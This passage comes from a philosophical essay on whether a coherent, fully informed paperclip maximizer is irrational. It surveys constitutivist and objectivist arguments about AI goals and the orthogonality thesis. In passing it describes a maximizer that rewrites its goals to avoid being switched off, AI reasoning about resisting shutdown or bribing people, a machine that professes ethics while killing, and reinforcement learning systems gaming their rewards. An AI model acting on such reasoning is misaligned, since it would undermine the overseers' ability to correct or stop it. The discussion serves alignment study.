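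Bostrom calls this tendency of agents to protect their final goals "goal-content integrity". Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a human parallel. Gandhi doesn't want anyone to be murdered. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee the murders.

According to Arbital, this argument does not protect beliefs in the same way. A machine that thinks the sky is green might refuse to become one that thinks it is blue, because it thinks its successor would be wrong. But if the machine forms beliefs sensibly, it expects its sensors to provide information about the sky, so by its own standards it should look up and revise its belief accordingly. Wanting paperclips gives the machine no similar reason to change its goal in response to a sensor reading.

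Humans are often less careful with their ends. Bostrom notes that people let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what they value, and sometimes change them on purpose. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. She can endorse the change in advance if she already wants to become a parent, or to be the kind of person who loves somebody that way. The grass-counter might likewise have reason to learn to love music if he cares about enjoying himself as well as about grass.

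### When it pays to want something else

Bostrom lists several circumstances in which an artificial agent would change its final goals. An agent that wants to be compassionate may rewrite itself so that it is. One that rarely needs some complicated part of its goals may delete that part to save memory. Other agents may give it a reason to change by rewarding it for having goals they like, or by refusing to deal with it until they can see that it really cares about keeping its word.

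In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop the last of these possibilities in a story about a paperclip maximizer. The machine realizes that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but both sides know it would break the promise once it had nothing to fear. So it rewrites its utility function, the measure it uses to score outcomes, to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes.

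We can put some numbers on this. Suppose that if the machine keeps its single end, there is a 95% chance that the programmers will stop it after 1,000 paperclips and a 5% chance that it will go on to make a million. Its expected total is then

0.95 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,950

If the machine changes its goal and the programmers can see that it has, they leave it running and it makes 400,000 paperclips. Its old goal therefore gives it a reason to adopt the new one.

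In the story, the machine later adds the flourishing of humanity to its goals, because people outside its circle of concern would rightly fear it. It rewrites its code so that outsiders can check what it wants. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to, and it searches itself for hidden code that might change it back.

Miller and colleagues set three conditions for most changes of this kind. The agent must expect to do better by its old standard, it must care how others will treat it, and others must be able to observe at least part of its goals. A machine far more powerful than everyone else would have no reason to change its goal, but one among thousands of equally powerful rivals might abandon nearly all of it to survive.

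The new goals needn't be kind. An agent might benefit from a sincere desire for revenge, since it would deter attackers. The machine in the story never finds anything wrong with wanting paperclips, because it changes its goals only to get more of them. Similarly, the grass-counter could come to love a man's dogs because the man owned the finest lawns and admitted only people who sincerely loved them, and we wouldn't conclude that counting grass had been irrational.

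The counterexample doesn't refute step 3 of the transfer argument. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis, that almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in any environment, from a weak one, that each such combination is possible in at least one environment. They reject only the strong thesis. Step 3 needs only one environment in which a coherent and informed maximizer could keep its end, and an environment without rivals meets that requirement.

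### Petersen's argument from coherence

All of this assumes that the machine knows what a paperclip is. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that it could know this from the start. Programmers couldn't settle in advance every question about what counts, such as whether to include staples, or paperclips that are 20 nanometres long, that snap at a touch, or that have no paper left to hold. A machine that considers switching to staples may first have to work out whether its goal ever excluded them.

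Petersen thinks an agent can settle such questions by looking for the specification that fits best with its other goals and beliefs. This lets him avoid the argument that nobody can learn a final end. When Scrooge comes to care more about good cheer than about money, he may be working out what he really wants rather than serving some further goal he had all along. Coherence can guide him without being a goal itself.

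Petersen then argues that coherence would make a very intelligent machine ethical. A coherent plan must fit what the agent will want later, which is why a man who schemes against his own future self seems divided. But software can copy and modify itself, so there may be no sharp difference between a machine's future self and a separate machine that carries on its project. Petersen borrows Bostrom's idea that we could identify such agents by following a "teleological thread", a line of agents connected by their goals.

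Petersen adds that the machine would trace its goal back to the human designers who started its project. They wanted paperclips for holding paper, so the machine should come to want useful paperclips. If the designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on her old boss at an office supply shop, the machine will see that her goals came from those of other people. Because there is no clear place to stop, the machine ends up seeking coherence among everybody's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

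The backward step is the hardest to accept. A maximizer cares about its successors because they will make paperclips, but its predecessors' work is already done. Their wishes matter to it if its end is to carry out what they intended. Petersen's later paper borrows Bostrom's example of a machine whose final goal is to realize the values that someone has described in a sealed envelope. That machine would have good reason to study the person who wrote the description. A machine whose end is simply paperclips can understand its designers perfectly without adopting their aims, just as a woman can understand why her parents raised her to be a dentist and still prefer to drive a bus.

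Vagueness in the machine's goal could also lead to a worse result. If the machine is unsure whether tiny paperclips count, it might decide that they do because they are easy to make. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", in which an agent changes what it wants to match what it can easily get, like someone who decides that grapes out of reach weren't worth eating.

The argument also doesn't cover every maximizer. Petersen admits that programmers might be able to specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and that the simple goal of making as many of these as possible might be enough for a superintelligence. He suspects it wouldn't be, perhaps because an agent with a huge range of possible means must have a complicated goal, but he offers this only as a "maybe". If he is wrong, the maximizer in the transfer argument keeps its end, because we can stipulate that the end is precise.

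Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. Each claim in his argument may be plausible even if the argument as a whole is much less so. For instance, six independent claims with an 82% chance each have about a 30% chance of all being true. In 2020 he described his paper as the best comfort he could find in response to Bostrom, and called that comfort "pretty cold".

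### Korsgaard and the coherent gangster

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives constitutivists a more ambitious argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). When a person wants something, she can step back and ask whether to act on the desire. To answer, she needs a conception of herself, such as being a mother or a doctor, that makes certain things worth doing. These roles matter to her only because she is a reflective being who needs reasons in order to live and act. Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values anything must value this capacity in herself, which Korsgaard calls her humanity. She then argues that reasons are by nature shareable, so the same person must also value the humanity of others.

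If this is right, a coherent agent can't care only about paperclips. But it is hard to see where a sufficiently determined villain would contradict himself. G. A. Cohen, replying to Korsgaard in the same book, described a mafioso who lives sincerely by a code of strength and honour and despises ordinary morality. He reflects, and his conception of himself gives him reason to break people's legs. Petersen cites a similar reply from Gibbard, who thought a Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering could be thoroughly coherent.

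Korsgaard answers that the mafioso has stopped reflecting too soon. If he went on, he would see that his role matters only because his humanity does, and that he has to give up the role. The mafioso can reply that he values strength itself and would see no worth in a weak man, including himself if he were weak. The maximizer can reply even more simply that the importance it gives paperclips doesn't depend on its own importance, since it would melt itself down if that produced more of them.

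### Smith's ideal agent

Smith gave up convergence but still hoped to show that immoral people are making a mistake. In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) thinks constitutivism is a promising way to argue that each of us would act morally if we had and used the capacity to respond rationally to our circumstances. His later version begins with what makes something a good example of its kind. A parasite is better as a parasite the more successfully it feeds on its host. Similarly, an agent is better as an agent the more reliably it finds out what the world is like and satisfies its desires.

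Smith holds that an ideal agent does what it has most reason to do in any circumstances it might face, and that its success is no accident. He argues that a Humean ideal agent, whose desires need only be informed, general and unified, depends too much on luck to succeed. For example, a man may want to spend all his money on motorbikes at twenty but will want a pension at sixty, and other people may want things they can only get by stopping him.

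Smith therefore requires an ideal agent to have two further final desires, which he calls desires to help and not to interfere. It must want all agents to have the capacity to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and it must want not to interfere with anyone's use of that capacity unless that use would interfere with others. On this view, an agent that lacks these desires is open to rational criticism, however coherent its other desires are. Ideal agents also live among other ideal agents, so none of them has to rely on being stronger than the others.

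This argument fits the maximizer poorly. Its end never changes, so it has no future self with different plans to protect against. Other agents may interfere with it, but it can build better defences. If it wanted to help others, that desire would protect them but wouldn't make them want to protect it. Smith can reply that agents are all more secure in a world where they help each other than in one where each depends on its own power. That seems true, but it compares whole worlds, and the machine can change only what it does in this one.

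Even if the standard is correct, one can ask why the machine should try to meet it. A tapeworm that spares its host may be a poor parasite, but nobody thinks this gives it a reason to do more harm. David Enoch raised a general objection of this kind in 2006 by imagining a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim constitutivists think all agents have. If agency commits the machine to helping people, it can say it is content to be a shmagent and go on making paperclips. According to *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, Enoch holds that no account of agency can ground authoritative norms without assuming something that constitutivism can't supply.

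Constitutivists often reply that nobody can stand outside agency to ask this question, because anyone who asks for a reason is already deliberating. This reply works better against a philosopher than against the maximizer, which may never ask whether its end is justified. Arbital stresses that a maximizer choosing a new decision procedure need only ask how many paperclips will result. But Smith wants to show that such a machine is open to criticism even if it ignores the criticism, and he never claimed that his argument would stop it.

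### Who would be condemned?

If a constitutivist argument succeeded by relying only on what all agents share, it would apply to humans as well as to a paperclip maximizer. A constitutivist who condemned the machine on these grounds couldn't excuse a coherent Caligula who cared only about torture, or even a coherent man who cared only about grass.

Rawls's grass-counter may do better than the maximizer, because he can care about other things too. He can meet Smith's standard by wanting to help people and not interfere with them, and still count grass in his free time. The maximizer can't add these desires without ceasing to be a maximizer, since by definition it has only one final end. So every paperclip maximizer would fail Smith's standard, but only some grass-counters would. The difference is in how many things they care about, so a man who cared only about counting grass would fail as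 well.

Smith thinks an agent has reasons only if it can understand that failing to do what it has reason to do, without an excuse, leaves it open to criticism. Infants, magpies and great white sharks can't understand this, so he thinks they have desires but no reasons. The same might be true of a maximizer that only calculated how to make paperclips. It would then escape Smith's criticism, but a subjectivist who accepted his restriction couldn't say that it had most reason to make paperclips either. A maximizer that did understand criticism would be in the same position as a human who understood it.

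Korsgaard begins with the way human beings reflect on their desires. If her argument depends on a feature of that reflection which the machine lacks, it may show that Caligula is irrational without showing that the maximizer is. That would be the opposite of what people hope to show when they accept the human eccentric as rational but reject the machine.

### Can every desire lead to the same reasons?

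Mark Schroeder tries to get universal reasons without adding any ends. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), he defends the Humean view that a person's reasons depend on her desires. In his best-known example, Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. Schroeder holds that a fact is a reason for someone to act when it helps explain why the act would promote the object of one of her desires.

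Some actions might promote the object of any desire. Seeking true beliefs is a plausible example, because almost any project can fail if the person pursuing it is mistaken about the facts. Everyone would then have a reason to seek the truth, and would still have one if their desires changed. Schroeder suggests that moral reasons could work in the same way, though he doesn't prove that they do. If they did, the grass-counter and the maximizer would both have reasons to help a stranger, based on their desires to count grass and make paperclips.

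Schroeder makes this easier by holding that an action promotes a desire if it makes the desired result even somewhat more likely than doing nothing would. By that standard there are reasons for some very odd actions. He accepts, for example, that you have a reason to eat your car, because it contains iron and you need iron. He thinks we don't notice such reasons because they are so bad.

The maximizer's reason to spare Bob may therefore be too weak to protect him. Bob might one day invent a better wire-bending machine, which gives the maximizer some reason to keep him alive, but his body also contains a few grams of iron. If a reason's weight depended on how many paperclips would result from acting on it, the machine might well choose the iron. Schroeder rejects that way of weighing reasons. He argues that a reason's weight depends on how much weight agents have reason to give it when they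 deliberate, so a weak desire can support a strong reason. For this account to protect Bob, Schroeder would have to show that even an agent that cares only about paperclips has reason to give Bob's life more weight than his iron.

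## Do objectivists' reasons for calling eccentrics irrational apply to the machine?

An objectivist can say that death would be terrible for Bob, and that this gives any agent a reason not to kill him, whatever the agent wants. She doesn't have to argue that his life affects the supply of paperclips. But objectivists have criticized human eccentrics on several grounds, not all of which apply to a machine.

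A critic can accuse an agent of neglecting its own suffering, neglecting that of others, or pursuing something worthless. Derek Parfit's hedonist, who ignores pain on future Tuesdays, neglects his own suffering. Caligula neglects other people's. The grass-counter neglects neither, so his critics have to say that his goal is worthless.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that some desires are irrational in themselves, even when they rest on no false belief. He opposes the view that a desire gives its owner a reason as long as it would survive clear thinking and full knowledge. A defender of that view might say that nobody who thought clearly would prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Parfit answers that if she defines clear thinking to rule out such preferences, she has already granted that they are irrational. If she is predicting how people would think,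 she may be wrong. Even if she is right, her theory should explain what would be wrong with the preference if somebody had it. This answer matters more for the maximizer, because reflection seems unlikely to change what it wants.

Parfit calls anything open to even mild rational criticism "irrational", much as someone might call every moral fault "wicked". His charge that eccentrics are irrational is therefore weaker than it sounds.

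### Neglecting one's own suffering

Parfit stipulates that his hedonist knows the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. The man isn't doing penance or trying to toughen himself, either of which might justify choosing the worse pain. The only point he can offer in favour of the Tuesday agony is that it falls on a Tuesday, and Parfit thinks this is no reason to prefer it.

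Because the hedonist is so bizarre, Parfit compares him with people who are closer to normal. Most of us care more about the near future than the distant future, and many writers call this irrational. Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. It is hard to see why pain should matter half as much just because it comes in week 53 instead of week 52.

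All these people face future pain, but a machine that feels nothing can't neglect its own suffering because it has none. If it feeds one of its steel arms into the wire press, it loses a tool but feels no pain.

Suppose instead that engineers build a maximizer that can suffer. It will accept agony to make one extra paperclip. Unlike the hedonist, it can name something it gets in return, so a critic has to show that a paperclip isn't worth the agony. Her objection to the machine's suffering then depends on an objection to its goal.

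The Tuesday case still matters to the transfer argument. If the hedonist is coherent and informed but irrational, then coherence and information aren't enough to make an agent rational. Step 2 would then be false, and we couldn't infer that the machine is rational just because it is coherent and informed. But this wouldn't show that the machine is irrational. A critic would need a different objection to show that.

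### Neglecting the suffering of others

An objectivist may hold that anyone who can prevent agony has a reason to prevent it. This principle doesn't require the agent to resemble the sufferer. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone has a reason to treat one, and a machine that has never felt anything could likewise have a reason to leave Bob alone.

Parfit was more cautious, writing in 1984 that having no concern for others is deplorable but may not be irrational. But he did call a pattern of concern irrational if it draws an arbitrary line. His example is a man who gives generously to flood victims living less than a mile from his home but won't help those a mile and a quarter away. The man cares far less about people beyond the one-mile line, and he isn't following a rule he adopted to limit his charity.

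Parfit objects to treating similar people differently for no reason. The maximizer does not do this, because it is equally indifferent to everyone. If engineers made it care about the people in its own factory but not the people across the road, it would be less dangerous but, by Parfit's standard, more clearly irrational.

To criticize the ordinary maximizer, an objectivist needs the stronger claim that rationality requires everyone to care about the needs of others. Parfit says his theory is compatible with this claim, but he leaves open whether to accept it. If the claim is true, even an agent with no desire to help people has a reason to help them. The claim therefore applies to both Caligula and the maximizer. It applies to the grass-counter only in some circumstances, for example if a child is drowning in the park pond and he wants to finish counting first.

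### Pursuing something worthless

Parfit also thinks it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. He applies this test generously. In an example he takes from Thomas Nagel, someone wants there to be parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket. Parfit calls this "an excellent whim" because such an idea can simply be appealing, though he thinks parsley in the sea is a poor whim. He even defends couples who want to die at the height of their ecstasy so that it will never fade.

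By this standard, wanting one paperclip on the moon might be a fine whim, and wanting a few thousand in an office cupboard is sensible. Wanting the trillionth paperclip for its own sake, when no paper is left to hold, is much harder to defend, and so is wanting to know how many blades of grass there are in a park.

But the grass-counter has a defence that the maximizer lacks. Parfit says that if I want to eat something because I like the taste, my desire can't be irrational, even if the food disgusts everyone else. Even an irrational desire can indirectly give someone a reason. A claustrophobic man who knows that a small room is safe still has a reason to leave, because he intensely dislikes being there. Parfit's general point in *Rationality and Reasons* (2001) is that satisfying a desire may bring pleasure and frustrating it may bring distress, and these facts can give us reasons although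 the desire itself does not.

An objectivist can say that the grass-counter's total is worthless and still grant that he has a reason to count, because he loves counting and would be miserable without it. She can't say this of a machine that feels nothing, because it has nothing to gain from its worthless end. On this ground the machine is easier to criticize than the man, even though it is so unlike us.

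The table below shows how the charges apply to each agent. Its last row describes the harmless machine that makes a few paperclips a day from scrap.

| Agent | Neglects its own suffering? | Neglects others' suffering? | Pursues something worthless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hedonist | Yes, on future Tuesdays | Parfit doesn't say | No, he wants good experiences |
| Grass-counter | No | Only if someone needs his help | The total is worthless, but his enjoyment isn't |
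| Coherent Caligula | No | Yes | Yes, and his end is worth avoiding |
| Maximizer that feels nothing | It has none to neglect | Yes | Yes, and it enjoys nothing |
| Scrap-metal machine that feels nothing | It has none to neglect | No | Yes, and it enjoys nothing |

Calling an end worthless matters little when nobody gets hurt. For example, an objectivist can consistently call the scrap-metal machine's end pointless, but few people would mind if the machine carried on.

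### Chappell on helium

Carlsmith suggested that, on externalist realism, helium might turn out to matter most. In *Ruling out Helium-Maximizing* (2021), Chappell answers that it couldn't. He thinks the basic truths about what matters could not have been different, and that we already know some of them, including that pain is bad and that helium isn't the ultimate good. Only someone who doubts that we know anything about value has to take the helium possibility seriously.

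Chappell compares two explanations of why we shouldn't maximize helium. An internalist can say that whatever we ought to do must appeal to us on ideal reflection, and that maximizing helium never would. Chappell prefers to say that people matter and helium doesn't, because he wants to be able to say that a fool who might want nothing but helium even after ideal reflection is mistaken. He also thinks "people are what really matter" explains what's wrong with maximizing helium better than "I would never care about it that much".

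Chappell might also be nearly certain that he would never accept prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, however long he reflected. His view still allows him to admit that it might be true. An internalist can't admit this, because on an internalist view the truth can't differ from what Chappell would accept after ideal reflection.

This argument also applies if we replace helium with paperclips and the fool with a machine. The ground for criticism is that people matter, which doesn't depend on who is doing the maximizing. An agent can therefore be coherent, fully reflective and wrong. Chappell's premise is also fairly favorable to the grass-counter. If well-being matters for its own sake, a man who enjoys himself is at least promoting something that matters.

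The machine could make the same argument in reverse, claiming to know already that paperclips matter and people don't. Chappell can only reply that the machine's claim is false and ours is true. That reply is consistent, since a geologist can know the age of the Earth without persuading a determined creationist. But the geologist can point to rocks that the creationist has to explain away, and it isn't clear what comparable evidence Chappell could offer the machine. Chappell shows that a realist needn't worry that helium might be the highest good, but he gives a subjectivist little reason to become a realist.

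### Having a reason and being irrational

Even if the machine has a reason to spare Bob, it might be unable to recognize that reason, and it might not be irrational for ignoring it.

In his 2001 paper, Parfit separates reasons, which facts give us, from rationality, which depends on what we believe. If you falsely believe that your hotel is on fire, it may be rational to jump into the canal, although you have no reason to. If a dangerous treatment would save your life and you don't know this, you have most reason to take it, but taking it would be irrational.

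Ignorance can't excuse the maximizer, because we have stipulated that it is fully informed. Parfit says that when we know the relevant facts, the most rational act is the one we have most reason to do. So if the maximizer knows that melting down Bob's hospital bed will kill him, and has most reason not to melt it down, then doing so is irrational on Parfit's view. Full information therefore makes a coherent eccentric, human or machine, more open to this criticism.

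T. M. Scanlon, also an objectivist about reasons, uses "irrational" more narrowly than Parfit does in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He thinks a person is irrational in the clearest sense when his attitudes conflict with his own judgments about reasons, as when he judges that he has overwhelming reason to see a dentist but doesn't intend to go. The grass-counter doesn't judge that he ought to stop counting, and the maximizer doesn't judge that it ought to spare Bob, so in Scanlon's sense both may be badly mistaken about their reasons without being irrational. Much of the difference from Parfit is verbal, since Parfit admits that he is stretching the word. Neither philosopher gives us grounds for judging the man and the machine by different standards.

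The objectivists' reasons might not apply, though, if the machine lacks certain abilities. Scanlon describes a rational creature as one that can recognize reasons, assess them and be moved by them. A maximizer that only calculated how to make paperclips would never treat anything as counting for or against an action. Calling it irrational for killing Bob would make no more sense than calling one of Smith's sharks irrational for biting a swimmer, though we could still say that Bob's death is terrible and that the engineers should switch the machine off.

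A different maximizer might weigh evidence, change its mind about steel prices when given a good argument, and still be unable to see that Bob's agony counts against anything. Scanlon argues that a person who is blind to moral reasons, and so can't see why injuring me should count against his action, still holds that it doesn't count, and that this is a fault in his attitude towards me. By the same reasoning, the machine's blindness would explain its mistake without excusing it.

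A person can be wrong without being to blame for it. A tone-deaf critic who calls a symphony shapeless is wrong, however hard he listened. Some philosophers think it is unfair to blame people for failing to see what they could not have seen, and that is a good reason to be careful about blaming him.

One might object that the machine has no reason to spare Bob if it could never respond to one. Parfit's patient doesn't know about his reason to take the treatment, but he could learn about it. The machine may know everything about Bob's nerves and still never treat his pain as a reason. An objectivist can answer that an agent capable of responding to some kinds of reasons also has the reasons it can't respond to. This seems the most natural answer for someone who thinks that Caligula has a reason to stop torturing people, since he may be just as unable to respond to it.

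Whether the machine is irrational or merely outside rational criticism depends on whether it makes judgments about reasons at all. The grass-counter clearly does, since he charges a fair fee, checks his proofs, and can presumably see why someone might want to be a doctor.

### What the verdict predicts

Bostrom formulated his orthogonality thesis to allow that a highly intelligent machine could be like the maximizer even if the maximizer is irrational. The thesis is about intelligence in the instrumental sense. He chose "intelligence" over "rationality" because some philosophers take rationality to require more than that, and he used Parfit's hedonist to illustrate the difference.

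Bostrom takes no position on whether the hedonist is irrational. His argument requires only that the man could be intelligent. The hedonist could book his Tuesday operation months ahead, find the best surgeon and negotiate a lower price. He might lack some sensitivity to objective reasons and still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

Bostrom extends this to morality. Suppose there are objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully grasped them would be moved to act on them. A machine might be an excellent planner but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Or it might have the relevant beliefs and be moved a little by some of them, but a strong enough standing desire for paperclips might outweigh that motivation.

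Bostrom focuses on intelligence because he wants to know what systems like the paperclip maximizer would do. Someone trying to guess a chess program's next move gains nothing by asking whether winning at chess is worthwhile. He grants that it can matter whether a system is rational or moral, but warns that an irrational or immoral one may still be very powerful.

### Would a brilliant machine see that paperclips are worthless?

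In *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog draws the opposite lesson from the Tuesday case. He thinks a machine far cleverer than the mathematician John von Neumann would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't, and would change its behaviour accordingly, just as a fully rational hedonist would stop ignoring Tuesdays.

He considers the reply that the machine might become good only at planning. He says a machine capable of taking over the world would have to reason well about nearly everything, including mathematics and what is possible or necessary. If it can discover such truths, he sees no reason why it couldn't discover moral truths too. We can imagine a brilliant person who rejects evolution, but we wouldn't expect a superb general reasoner to do so. He thinks we can likewise imagine a brilliant maximizer but shouldn't expect one.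 His claim is about what is likely, and he gives Bostrom's thesis roughly even odds. The argument depends on moral realism, which he thinks is about 85% likely.

A commenter called yefreitor objected that this misreads Parfit. On yefreitor's reading, the hedonist is irrational because he wants something ridiculous, even though he isn't ignorant of anything and has thought things through. Anyone who assumes that a sufficiently intelligent agent would also be rational in this sense is assuming what the post set out to prove.

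Chappell also disagrees, although he is a moral realist himself. In his comments on the post, he compares intelligence to procedural rationality (weighing evidence and avoiding incoherence) and wisdom to substantive rationality. On his view, future-Tuesday indifference may be compatible with perfect intelligence and still be "objectively crazy". He points out that many smart philosophers hold misguided views.

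Bentham's Bulldog answered Chappell's first comment by repeating that a very smart agent would work out moral truths just as it would work out truths about necessity. Chappell replied that false views about necessity might turn out to be incoherent, in which case good reasoning alone could expose them, but false moral views don't seem incoherent.

He then asks us to picture the space of possible beliefs as a huge spider's web with many clusters rather than a single centre. Each cluster is a set of beliefs that fit together as well as beliefs can. We each start somewhere in the web, and reasoning leads us along a strand towards greater coherence. But nothing distinguishes the true cluster from the coherent false ones, so a thinker who starts in the wrong place may reason perfectly and never reach the truth.

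Bentham's Bulldog responded that reasoning lets us grasp new truths as well as make our existing beliefs more coherent. On this view, someone who saw nothing irrational in Future-Tuesday indifference could come to see that it is irrational by reflecting on it.

Chappell has the stronger argument here. People do seem to have discovered through reflection that slavery is wrong, but most of them already cared about some other people, so we can learn little from their progress about a mind that starts by caring only about paperclips. Another commenter, Brendan Mooney, pointed out that extra intelligence may help least with the most obvious moral truths. It is hard to imagine anyone who is too ignorant to know the relevant facts about turning everyone into paperclips. The machine already knows what will happen to Bob, so if it is missing something, that is probably not more information of the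 same kind.

### Could a machine think about everything except its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021) raise a related doubt in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They accept that instrumental intelligence, which serves a given goal and never questions it, can go with any goal, but they doubt that this is true of general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. They say that people who fear a superintelligent machine use "intelligence" in both senses, imagining general intelligence when they argue that the machine would escape human control and instrumental intelligence when they argue that it could have any goal.

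People can step outside a task. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to have fun, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Its admirers and critics expect it to realize that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why, if it can look beyond the board to think about banks, it would stop before thinking about its goal.

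Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a machine whose goal is to win at Go needn't give up that goal. It can consider whether some things matter more than Go and conclude that they don't. He compares the thought that some things matter more to the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent agent is *less* likely to accept because it is false. If "bad" means bad for winning at Go, and killing everyone has no effect on the number of wins, then it is also false that killing everyone is bad.

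An objectivist will reply that "bad" doesn't mean that. Häggström anticipates this and tries meanings that don't depend on the machine's goal, such as "breaks the Ten Commandments" or "reduces the world's balance of pleasure over suffering". The machine could agree that killing everyone is bad in either sense and not care. To make it care, he thinks, three things would have to be true:

1. There is an objectively true morality.
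2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

Häggström calls this combination "the Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it is true, but admits that most of his case would fail if it were. He had argued that a machine which gave up paperclips for something worthier could never really have had paperclips as its final goal. He concedes that this argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of that kind. He also warns that a moral machine might not spare us. If maximizing pleasure were the true morality, the machine might rearrange our atoms into something that feels more pleasure than we do.

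### Does knowing what is right make an agent do it?

The third part of the Tall Order resembles internalism about moral judgment, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. (This view differs from Carlsmith's internalist realism.) Dung notes in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that many specialists accept the views such an argument relies on. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65% of those working on metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45% leaned the other way.

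Dung argues that internalism wouldn't make the machine less dangerous. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give wise advice, but never be moved by any of it. An internalist can accept that such a person is possible, but denies that the professor *sincerely* judges that she ought to do what her papers recommend. A machine might likewise say that killing is wrong and go on turning people into paperclips. Internalism implies only that the machine doesn't mean what it says.

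This reply casts doubt on one part of the Tall Order without refuting it outright. If an agent needs the right motivation to count as making moral judgments at all, intelligence may not be enough to give it moral knowledge. The internalist can keep the third claim only by making the second much less plausible.

Dung also points to reinforcement learning, where researchers can train a system to do well by almost any measure, including a pointless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect rewards by going in circles instead of playing properly. Dung treats the measure as the system's goal in a thin sense, though not everyone would accept this. He leaves open whether training on such varied measures could produce a system that handles a wide range of complex tasks in the real world.

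Morality and intelligence might go together in practice if engineers couldn't separate them. Dung reports that Peter Railton suggested something similar in 2020. Learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to other people's interests may depend on each other, so that it would be hard to remove one without damaging the other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. These models learn from human arguments, which contain both facts and values, and people want answers that are both correct and decent. The paper concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models and that they avoid the paperclip scenario.

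This is some evidence about machines that learn mainly from human writing. It is weaker evidence about what those machines would *do*, because Dung's unmoved professor also gives good ethical answers. It is no evidence about a machine that engineers have trained in some other way to want only paperclips.

*Against Coercion* (2026) makes the bolder claim that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objectively correct values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also says that moral agents, unlike falling stones, can break the laws that apply to them, and that this is why we praise and blame them. Such an agent may know a moral law perfectly well and still break it. So the paper's conclusion doesn't follow from realism and agency alone, unless a "genuine moral agent" is by definition one that obeys moral laws.

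### Knowing what one ought to do

Suppose the machine somehow gets past all these obstacles and knows that it ought to spare Bob. In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Justin Clarke-Doane, a philosopher at Columbia University, accepts Timothy Williamson's view that there are truths about what we ought to do and that we know many of them, but he denies that knowing them settles what to do. On his view, the machine would still have to settle whether to spare Bob.

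He imagines two communities with different standards for what an agent ought to do. By one standard, it ought to kill one person to save five, and by the other, it ought not to. Both communities may know everything about both standards and agree that each uses the word "ought" to refer to its own. They still have a practical conflict, and a visitor who understands both standards still has to decide which to follow. Learning that she *ought* to follow the first doesn't help her, because by the second standard she "ought" to follow the second.

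The maximizer could be in the same position. It might know that it ought to spare Bob, and also that it "ought" to melt him down by a rival standard that counts only the number of paperclips. Clarke-Doane's point is that this knowledge leaves the machine's question about what to do unanswered, which is a different problem from lacking motivation or being weak-willed.

One might reply that the true standard marks a deeper division in the world than its rivals do. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and everything one community calls tasty happens to contain a particular chemical element. That community's word may pick out a neater category, but this doesn't show that its members have better taste.

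A realist can also deny that any question remains. When the machine asks whether to do what it ought to do, she may say that either it is asking whether it *ought* to, and the answer is obviously yes, or it isn't asking anything. This seems to be her best reply. Clarke-Doane says she must then explain how knowledge settles the question. If settling is one more factual relation, a rival relation will settle it the other way. If settling is a commitment to act, then the commitment has closed the question, not the knowledge. He thinks expressivists such as Gibbard avoid this difficulty, because on their view judging that one ought to do something is already much like deciding to do it.

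Clarke-Doane's argument applies to human eccentrics too. If a friend convinced the grass-counter that he ought to retrain as a doctor, the grass-counter would still have to decide whether to do it. The thought of a sick child or a wish not to disappoint his friend might sway him, whereas the maximizer would consider only how its choice affected the number of paperclips.

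## Do intuitions weaken when the agent is not human, and what would that show?

Objectivists often rely on intuition when they criticize human eccentrics. Chappell, for example, imagines someone who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays and simply finds him irrational. A reader who shares this reaction may feel less sure about a machine. An objectivist then has to decide whether the machine is less irrational or only harder to judge.

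Researchers have studied a related change in people's judgments by asking them about imaginary aliens whose goal is very like the paperclip maximizer's.

### The pentagon-makers

Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), gave 223 students at Baruch College in New York a questionnaire about two crimes. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. The students imagined that a classmate thinks the act is wrong and someone else thinks it is permissible. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong.

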